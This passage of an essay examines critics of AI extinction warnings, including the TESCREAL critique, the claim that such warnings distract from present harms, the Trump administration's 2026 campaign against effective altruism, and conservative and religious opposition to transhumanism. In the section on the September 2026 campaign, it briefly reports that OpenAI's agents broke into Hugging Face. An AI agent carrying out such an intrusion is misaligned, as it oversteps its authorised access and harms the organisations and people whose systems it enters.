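The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on its claims about eugenics or utopia. Engineers normally test a product against the job it has to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can design a test to show that it is safe. One example is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

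This argument supports some of the movements' fears. If nobody can test a general system properly, there is reason to worry about catastrophic failures as well as everyday ones. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that advanced technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Yudkowsky also wants AI research to stop, although he and Torres would each hate the other's ideal future.

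### Safety as a way to avoid accountability

Companies that build AGI often describe themselves as protecting humanity from it. Gebru and Torres think this gives the companies credit for preventing an imaginary disaster while they cause real harm. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and told *Time* magazine that the work had left them "mentally scarred". Gebru recalled that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared with his own. A writer in Undark suggested that companies warn about hypothetical threats because doing so costs them far less than repairing the damage they are already causing.

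The treatment of the Kenyan workers would be just as wrong if OpenAI had never mentioned extinction. To establish that talk of safety helped the company escape blame, Gebru and Torres would need to show that journalists or regulators would otherwise have pursued it harder. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, casts doubt on this. It points out that AI companies' recent statements deal closely with immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements restricted discussion of harms of every kind. The agreements suggest that the company was trying to avoid criticism in general, without relying on talk of extinction in particular.

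The accusation is plausible for particular companies, and it is a good reason to judge them by what they do. It doesn't fit campaigners such as Yudkowsky well, because they are asking governments to stop those companies altogether. A company can also exploit a real danger, just as an arms manufacturer can profit from a real threat of war.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

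Many people who have never heard of TESCREAL make a related but separate complaint, that warnings about extinction distract from harms such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

This could happen in several ways. Warnings might make AI seem more powerful and so attract investment, or they might make technology executives more prominent in debates about regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments* questions each causal step. The release of ChatGPT probably increased both investment in AI and fear of it, so the fear need not have caused the investment. Even if warnings did attract investors, it would not follow that anyone paid less attention to discrimination.

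The simplest version of the claim is that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recorded their plans in advance (preregistration) so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The researchers compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

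The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants only read some headlines during a survey. People can also worry about two dangers more easily than a parliamentary committee can find time for hearings on both or a foundation can find money to fund work on both.

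*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI, draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on political agendas, funding and regulation an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. Biden's executive order, however, addressed both kinds of danger.

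Whether attention to extinction is a distraction also depends on how likely extinction is. Legislators waste any time they spend on a negligible danger, but time spent on a substantial one may be justified even if other problems get less attention. Critics who call the warning a distraction therefore first have to show that it is mistaken, and they cannot do so by pointing to how much attention it receives.

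## The charge from the Trump administration and technology investors

Gebru and Torres accuse AI companies of hiding behind the fear of extinction. Trump administration officials and several technology investors also think someone is exploiting that fear, but they blame effective altruists. They say a wealthy network linked to the movement manufactures fear of AI to control the technology or to protect the leading companies from competition. They also say the network's ethics conflict with ordinary loyalty to family and country.

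Grant records can show whether such a network exists and how much money it has. To show that its members act together, the accusers would need plans, messages or instructions. Motives are harder to establish, and have to be judged from what people stand to gain and what they do when their principles conflict with their interests.

### From Andreessen to Sacks

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set out the economic part of the charge in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (Andreessen, 2023). He divided the people who warn about AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms economists take from American Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked it because they could charge more for illegal drink. In AI, he argued, the Baptists sincerely expect a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit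 from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

This argument is stronger than an accusation of fraud because it works even if many of the people giving the warning are honest. Yudkowsky could be sincere and still help pass laws that benefit OpenAI. This is usually called regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Andreessen also had a plausible example. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had recommended a licensing system for AI above a certain capability, although Altman said that he opposed regulatory capture too.

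Andreessen said less to dispute the danger itself. He wrote that AI is a machine and will not come alive any more than a toaster will, but neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Bostrom's depends on the machine being alive.

In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which was much harsher. According to 404 Media, he called impeding AI "a form of murder" and listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names for a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he could have made a powerful case that delaying AI causes deaths, but spoiled it with a list of enemies. He wrote that these enemies were "bad ideas", not bad people. The campaign he described would have begun in the 1960s, before effective altruism existed, so it could not have been the work of effective altruists.

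Later critics named people. Vice President JD Vance had already suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, described a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

In November 2025 Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

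Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the figures in the same international polling were 40 per cent for Canada and 36 per cent for the Netherlands, and neither country has been a main target of these donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

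### The campaign of September 2026

The charge became a government campaign in September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Altman, Musk and Hassabis broadly agreed.

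Trump responded two days later in a telephone call to a technology conference. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The robots will not be taking over. The whole thing is a hoax." On Truth Social, he compared the warnings to claims of Russian interference in elections and to his own impeachments. Mother Jones quotes another post, in which he called the people giving the warnings "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and promised, without naming anyone, that the public would soon learn whom they were working for.

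The Defense Department's research office singled out effective altruism for blame, posting a picture of Trump saluting with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". On 15 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He also called it "a coordinated campaign to scare people" into decisions that would benefit "incumbents", meaning the companies already in the lead. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

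Trump and Michael made different accusations, since people who spread a hoax know it is false, while people with a deep-rooted ideology presumably believe it. Andreessen's comparison could reconcile the two, because a movement can contain both believers and profiteers, but neither Trump nor Michael said who belonged to which group.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, argued in an essay for The Free Press that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, according to a summary in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. He offered Bankman-Fried as a warning of how talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest. On X, Sankar compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards, a reporter for the Spanish news agency EFE. In his comparison, both groups claim special knowledge, whether of where history is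 going or of humanity's chances, and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everyone else for their own good.

Then a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Its author claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The author listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned Bankman-Fried and covered abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but it did not link those three subjects directly to Dario Amodei.

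*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, called the memo "a White House memo". That overstates its official standing, since Curi and Caputo's sources attributed it to a Trump political adviser who does not work at the White House. The memo is good evidence of what people around the president wanted him to believe, but not of a formal government finding.

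Some of the hostility to Anthropic predated the slowdown essay. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" that served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". In February, Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that need no human operator. Peter Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, suggests this refusal may be why the administration singled the company out.

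### How much money there is

Nobody seriously disputes that the network exists and is rich, but estimates of its funding differ widely. Weiss-Blatt counted more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. Pirate Wires (2026), in an essay first published by the magazine Compact, claimed that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism had given out $1.25 billion in 2025. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, estimated $5.9 billion over six years. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that total included left-of-centre political causes, general grantmaking and lobbying.

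The two larger figures are therefore poor measures of what the donors spend on AI. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. Singer says that GiveWell's donors have given over $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends. He also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people in the movement, who on average would have devoted 61 per cent of its resources to the present suffering of people and animals and 35 per cent to long-term causes, including AI safety. Robinson accepts that AI now gets the most emphasis, so the balance may have shifted since.

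The sums given for AI are still large and growing. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A second article in Pirate Wires (2026) predicted that stock market listings by the big AI companies would release well over $100 billion for philanthropy. The donors could spend much of that on mosquito nets or universities, but even a small share spent on AI would far exceed what the movement has spent on it so far.

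Anthropic's leaders deny being part of the effective altruism movement. Dario and Daniela Amodei have played down the connection, as has Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". These statements address the claim about the leaders' beliefs but not the one about money and staff, since *Time* magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early employees and funders. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy, part of the same network, also reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which became Anthropic's main competitor.

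### The case for coordination

*The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case that the network coordinates. In an October 2026 investigation, it described a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It presented the events of the summer as stages of one campaign.

The newspaper's account begins in late July. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with organisational support from the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. On 26 August METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a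 safety group, published a 91-page report on the attack. Coxon resigned two weeks later, and Amodei's essay followed.

At each stage the newspaper looked for links to effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and had been a director of a charity that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. Encode received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which were also among Redwood's largest donors. The leaders of METR and Redwood had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other links were a marriage, a past romance and a shared house.

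Some of the newspaper's details are doubtful. It says both congressmen accepted donations from Anthropic, but federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so the money must have come from employees or the company's political action committee. It describes Public First as mainly funded by Anthropic, whose share by July was probably closer to two-fifths. It says Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark was its president for years. It also calls Jason Crawford an effective altruist, though he is better known for promoting faster technological progress.

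These errors don't change the general picture. Many of the people who organised the letter and investigated the attack did come from effective altruism, or worked for groups that its donors support. That is unsurprising, because the movement paid for much AI safety work before other funders were interested. These shared ties are a reason to look for coordination, but people with the same training and donors would probably react similarly to the same event without a plan.

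The newspaper's best evidence concerns Coxon's resignation. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced it on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Two of them belonged to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe. It seems likely that at least some of these people knew about the announcement in advance.

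Coxon probably planned his publicity, and others may have helped him. Whistleblowers often plan their publicity, and newspapers often agree on a publication time in advance. But this doesn't show that anyone planned the summer's other events. Nobody has produced evidence that effective altruists arranged the Hugging Face attack, told Lieu to introduce his bill or commissioned Amodei's essay. Coxon would also be an odd choice of messenger for Anthropic, since he accused the company of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

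A reporter could use the same method to call the attack on effective altruism a coordinated operation by Peter Thiel's friends. Thiel co-founded *The Stanford Review* in 1987, Sacks was once its editor, and Sankar works for a company that Thiel co-founded. Those links are real, but they do not show that anyone asked the students to write the article.

The movement's representatives answer that it has no leader who could run such a campaign. Sjir Hoeijmakers heads Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He told AFP that having no leader was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". His answer is a better argument against central command than against cooperation. Large donors can shape a field without giving orders, because organisations know what kind of work is likely to get funded. Weiss-Blatt means this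 when she calls the ecosystem top-down rather than grassroots.

The Bull Moose Project adds that the movement hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as "cover". Any interest group would hire Republicans when they control the White House and Congress, but it is fair to ask whom the lobbyists represent.

### Profit and power

Dossier, a conservative newsletter, explains how capture would work. A giant company can afford the costs of safety rules, such as paying for outside evaluations, but a small competitor cannot. Companies that got ahead while there were few rules would "pull the ladder up behind them". The evaluators would come from the same social circle as the companies' safety staff. Vance likewise wondered whether the companies' requests for regulation were a "Trojan horse".

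This can happen, so the details of any proposed law matter. A costly licence for every developer would favour the largest companies. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models would mostly restrict the companies asking for them, although an agreed slowdown could also preserve those companies' lead. Amodei's proposal has both features, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would gain or lose from it.

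thezvi, a newsletter by the rationalist writer Zvi Mowshowitz, offers evidence against the idea that companies spread fear as marketing or to capture their regulators. When the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed AI workers about existential risk, most of those who spoke were former employees. Mowshowitz says that companies discourage current staff from discussing the subject, partly through workplace culture and partly by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted the public to be terrified would presumably let its most worried employees talk. Instead, the most worried employees often feel they have to resign first.

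In September, Bilal Chughtai left his job in safety research at Google DeepMind, saying that humanity might be running out of time. Robert O'Callahan left a Google team designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper the same month, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Josh Engels had left DeepMind for METR a few weeks earlier. People who give up jobs at Google are unlikely to be doing it to help Google or Anthropic limit competition, though a sceptic could say that Engels had only moved to another part of the network.

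The resignations are good evidence of sincerity, but they do little to weaken Andreessen's argument, because he never denied that the Baptists were sincere. An executive could quietly want rules that hurt competitors and still prefer that employees not alarm customers. To show that an executive wanted such rules, critics would need to find one that a company supported because of its effect on competitors, and the accounts of the September campaign do not identify one.

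The accusers also have interests at stake. Andreessen invests in start-ups that regulation might restrict, Palantir sells AI software to the military, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang called the warnings "made up", sells AI chips. Forlini reports that the administration feared a slowdown would help China and hurt the stock market. Rejecting opinions about AI because of financial interests would mean rejecting those of most people in this debate.

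Sankar's worry about power, which *The Economist* shared, is harder to dismiss. Some effective altruists think that a few careful people should build the most powerful AI before someone careless does. But the comparison with a revolutionary vanguard fits poorly when they ask Congress to pass laws, since voters can remove members of Congress. Leaving the decisions to the companies would also give a small group power over AI.

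### Loyalty to family and country

The charge is most accurate about the moral beliefs of leading effective altruists. The Pirate Wires essay begins with a parent who loves a daughter's smile more than a stranger's. It accuses effective altruists of treating that preference as an evolutionary defect because they think every sentient being has an equal moral claim. The original version, Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*, traces this idea to Singer's 1972 essay on famine and concludes that the movement's utopia "will entail dissolving America in the name of humanity". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* complains that the movement puts "utility" above "family, God, country and truth itself".

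Many of the movement's philosophers argue that distance and nationality don't affect how much a person's suffering matters. Critics are entitled to reject that view, as many philosophers do. But donors who take the movement's pledge give a tenth of their income and keep the rest for family, taxes and anything else, so in practice the movement asks for less than the essays suggest.

Critics also cite the movement's strangest arguments, including a 2015 article in which MacAskill and Askell argued that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering. Singer complains that the White House memo's author did the same to him, picking out his most controversial statements on other subjects without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced effective altruism. He thinks the author exaggerated his importance. He also says he has never been an AI "doomer" and has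 often criticised the movement for focusing too much on extinction, which makes him a poor choice as the philosopher behind the panic.

Robinson was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it could explain them better. Better explanations would help less with coverage like the *New York Post*'s story about the romantic life of Nate Soares, MIRI's president, which, as Mother Jones pointed out, barely discussed his work on AI.

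The ethics of effective altruism matter much less in a dispute over extinction than in one over foreign aid or shrimp farming, because extinction would kill American families along with everyone else. A parent who cares only about one daughter has as much reason as a utilitarian to want her to survive. Amy Kremer, who helped to organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, now campaigns for AI regulation on behalf of families. Her group, Humans First, grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, so some of Trump's allies suspect it is a front. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was.

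## Religious and populist opponents of transhumanism who fear AI

Some religious and populist conservatives despise transhumanists but accept a warning about AI that transhumanists helped to develop. They think that the people building AI want to replace humanity, or would not mind doing so, and this makes them more willing to believe that AI is dangerous.

Kremer's group, Humans First, has links to both critics of transhumanism and effective altruists. In *Episode 5289* (2026) of his podcast War Room, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, called it "Joe Allen's new group". Allen is one of the American right's most prominent critics of transhumanism. The group also has roots in the Center for AI Safety, which effective altruists helped to fund.

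### The argument from dignity and equality

Conservatives argued against transhumanism long before most of them thought about AI. Philosophers call their position bioconservatism, the view that people should not use biotechnology to remake human nature.

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush. In the council's 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, Kass and his colleagues considered uses of biotechnology besides curing disease, such as choosing children's traits, slowing ageing or improving moods with drugs. They worried about safety and unfairness, but also thought enhancement could make life worse even if it was safe and fair. A pill that makes someone happy for no reason separates the feeling from the achievements and relationships that ought to produce it. People who expected to live much longer might feel less urgency about raising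 children or doing anything serious.

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the council, put more weight on equality. When the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers to name the idea that most threatened human welfare, he chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argued that equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a human essence, which matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Americans had fought for generations over who counted as fully human before accepting that being human was enough to deserve equal rights. If transhumanists succeed in altering that essence, enhanced people may claim greater rights than everyone else. Others may then feel obliged to enhance themselves too, but people in the poorest countries would probably have no chance to do so.

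Fukuyama also doubted that anyone understood human nature well enough to improve it. He thought that good and bad traits are linked, so that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either. In his view, nobody can predict what else would change if scientists removed one trait.

Bostrom (2004) defended the movement in a reply also called *Transhumanism*. He thought Fukuyama was mistaken to base moral worth on a human essence, since the welfare of some animals matters too. This is a good objection to the idea that only humans count, but it does little to ease Fukuyama's political worry that enhanced people might treat ordinary people the way most people treat animals, caring about their welfare without giving them equal rights.

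Fukuyama did not mention AI in the essay, but both arguments apply to it. If rights came to depend on ability, humans could lose theirs to more able machines. His point about human nature also resembles Yudkowsky's argument that human values are so complicated that an AI with an incomplete version of them could create a world nobody wants. Fukuyama concluded that people should leave human nature alone, while Yudkowsky concluded that programmers had to understand human values much better before they built a superintelligence.

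### Hawley and the National Conservatives

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, linked AI to transhumanism in a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who sought a plant that would save him from death, and said that Silicon Valley's leaders were now on the same quest. He thought that money alone could not explain their "religious fervor" for AI, and traced it to Julian Huxley's transhumanism. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," in a passage his office highlighted in *ICYMI* (2025).

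Like Hawley, Gebru and Torres trace the AI race back to Huxley and eugenics, but Hawley is less careful with the evidence. He quoted Huxley's remark that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings" as evidence that Huxley wanted to elevate only an elite. But in the same 1957 essay, Huxley wrote that humanity could transcend itself "in its entirety", not just through an individual here and there. Hawley also gave no evidence for his claim that "untold numbers" of people in technology share Huxley's creed.

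Hawley worried mostly about harms from powerful people using AI. He warned that driverless vehicles could put 3.5 million truckers out of work, that technology companies already know almost everything about their customers, and that genetically modified people might one day rule over the rest. He proposed reserving most jobs for humans, letting people sue companies that use their data, protecting children from chatbots, and leaving states free to regulate AI. Like many AI safety campaigners, he also wanted the government to inspect the most advanced systems, but he did not discuss human extinction or AI escaping its makers' control.

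Hawley still describes the problem in moral and political terms. He wrote in *The American Covenant's Answer to AI* (2026) that AI was testing the moral covenant that binds Americans together. In another essay that month, which Tony's Kansas City quoted in *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), he called AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill" and said that Americans could not leave the choice to investors and engineers in Palo Alto. Rationalists would agree with him on that point, but their main fear is that a superintelligence would not remain anyone's tool.

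When someone posted the speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader commented that Hawley might be less attuned to existential risk than most effective altruists, but that alliances with people like him could help slow the development of AGI.

*The right's looming war over AI*, an article in the evangelical magazine WORLD, reported that many other speakers at the conference denounced transhumanism. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, accused AI developers of betraying their species, country and faith. He also confronted Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who had defended technology founders, and told him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism.

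A writer in *The American Conservative* was unconvinced and thought it silly to treat transhumanism as the movement's main enemy, since few people hold the idea and conservatives exaggerate its importance. Few people do call themselves transhumanists, but a small group with transhumanist hopes helped to found and fund DeepMind, and a few people in the field have been relaxed about the end of humanity. Moravec compared people to a spent rocket stage. Thiel, who in his lectures on the Antichrist attacks the campaigners who want to stop AI, hesitated before saying yes when asked in a 2025 *New York Times* interview whether he would prefer the human race to endure. However, the heads of the largest AI companies say they want AI to benefit people, and Hawley did not show that they secretly want something else.

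Even if he had, their motives could not show whether a superintelligent machine could overpower humanity. Their motives are still relevant, because someone who does not mind humanity being replaced will probably take fewer precautions against it. Yudkowsky is not building AI, so distrust of him is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk than distrust of the builders is to take it seriously.

### Bannon and Allen

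Allen, an editor for Bannon's *War Room*, defined transhumanism in Blaze Media's *The cyborg future is coming* as the quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". The definition covers Bostrom and the young Yudkowsky as well as the executives they now warn about. Someone who accepts it can therefore agree with the rationalists that a superintelligence might destroy humanity and still hold them partly responsible for making people want one.

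Bannon accepts more of the warning than Hawley did in his speech. On 15 September 2026, he and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appeared at a Washington conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute (AFP, *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment*, 2026). *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reported that both men said AI carried potentially catastrophic risks and that AI companies had amassed too much power. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and wanted Trump to issue orders first.

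Trump had just called the AI companies' warnings a hoax. Bannon distrusted the companies' executives but treated their warnings as a confession. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* quotes his statement that "oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied about the dangers of going so fast without guardrails.

Bannon also shares Andreessen's suspicion of regulatory capture. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he argued that new rules could give the largest companies a "moat" against competitors and let them shift their financial risks onto the public. Andreessen sees this as a reason to regulate less, but Bannon wants a powerful regulator, perhaps modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, which once controlled American nuclear technology. In May 2026 he backed a letter to Trump that Humans First organised and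 more than 60 of the president's allies signed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying that the letter called for "mandatory testing and government approval".

Bannon and the rationalists differ most over China. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty, which would need China's agreement. Bannon told NPR that he wants to "shut down" Chinese AI by cutting off its access to American technology, and only then take time to design regulation at home. He does not want to halt American development, although he has called for a slowdown. He would also expel Chinese nationals from American AI companies. That could do great damage, because many of the best AI researchers in the United States are Chinese. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there several years later. His plan also depends on China being unable to make much progress without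 American technology.

### Catholics and evangelicals

In January 2025, before Leo XIV became pope that May, two Vatican departments published a note on AI called *Antiqua et Nova*. The Boston Pilot's *Old and new* summarises the note's teaching that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that it is "a tool, not a person".

This conflicts with only part of the rationalists' argument. A machine would not need a soul or a body to make better plans than its makers, so it could be dangerous without thinking in the Vatican's sense. The note even uses the term "existential risk", in a passage on autonomous weapons, and says the danger demands serious attention.

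Leo chose his name in honour of Leo XIII, who had responded to the Industrial Revolution by defending workers. He published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. According to RNS's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he called on the world to "disarm" AI by freeing it from military and economic competition, and said regulation alone would not be enough. He warned that AI gives more power to people who already have money, expertise and data. Like Fukuyama, he held that human worth does not depend on ability, but he based this on religious teaching about the dignity of every person.

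Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped present the encyclical and said that AI companies work under incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing". This personal contact does not mean that the Pope endorsed Anthropic or its view of existential risk. Leo's reported concerns about inequality, work and the power of a few companies are closer to Hawley's than to Yudkowsky's.

Some American evangelicals have come closer to the rationalists' view of AI. In an open letter to Trump in May 2025, a group of them welcomed AI that could cure diseases but warned of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". AFP's *Pope's Call to Tame AI Sets Tone for Christian Leaders* (2025) noted that this echoed the language of Silicon Valley's "AI doomers". Johnnie Moore, one of the main signatories and the president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, gave AFP a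 religious reason for the same fear, saying it was dangerous for individuals to "assume for themselves godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else.

### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many of these people signed. The statement called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It did not propose a particular law or treaty, and the ban would not cover less capable AI.

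*Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) lists evangelical leaders and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck among the signatories. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton and Bengio signed too, as did tens of thousands of other people, including 5,000 through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

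People could sign for very different reasons. In a short introduction, the organisers listed worries about jobs, freedom, civil liberties, dignity, national security, loss of control and, last, human extinction. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes several signatories. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Bengio, by contrast, wanted scientists to find out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

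None of the signatories Hardin quotes mentioned transhumanists or effective altruists, or explained why they were willing to sign alongside them. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, came closest when he said that people should not present the issue as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists", because AGI was a challenge for all of humanity.

The statement was also so short that its supporters had little to explain. A commentator on a rationalist forum argued in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* that making people's opposition to superintelligence widely known was useful even if they had not agreed on a policy. The organisers gave a similar reason.

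The list of names is good evidence that people can fear superintelligence without sharing the rationalists' philosophy, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Many of the signatories have no expertise in AI, and some may have learned the argument from the safety movement. Moore's comment, for example, repeated phrases from the evangelicals' letter in May, and the contrast he drew between useful tools and uncontrollable machines is also central to the institute's campaign.

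It is also hard to tell how much hostility to transhumanism contributed. Hawley had attacked big technology companies for years before his speech, and might have distrusted their AI without ever hearing of Huxley. Conservatives have also heard the argument directly from rationalists. Two of The American Conservative's staff interviewed Soares on the magazine's *TAC Right Now* about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. A year later, while the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, the same magazine published *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), about the growing urgency of a political response to AI.

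### Where the allies would part

Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it reliably acts on the goals or values its makers intended. If someone could build an aligned superintelligence, Bostrom would probably welcome it. Moore would still object on moral grounds, and Hawley might be even more worried, because he fears the people who would own it. The statement is compatible with both views, since it would keep the ban in place without public support, even if there were a scientific consensus on safety.

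The allies also disagree about death. Yudkowsky still has his early hope that technology will let people live much longer. Hawley told his audience that human dignity is linked to frailty, and that people are "creatures, not deities". He would consider a machine that made everyone immortal a disaster even if it worked perfectly.

They may not agree about what to do during a pause either. Yudkowsky has suggested that scientists could use the time to make some people more intelligent, so that they could solve the alignment problem. Fukuyama warned against this kind of enhancement, and Hawley would probably see it as the beginning of the genetic caste system he fears.

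## The reply that the argument stands apart from its holders

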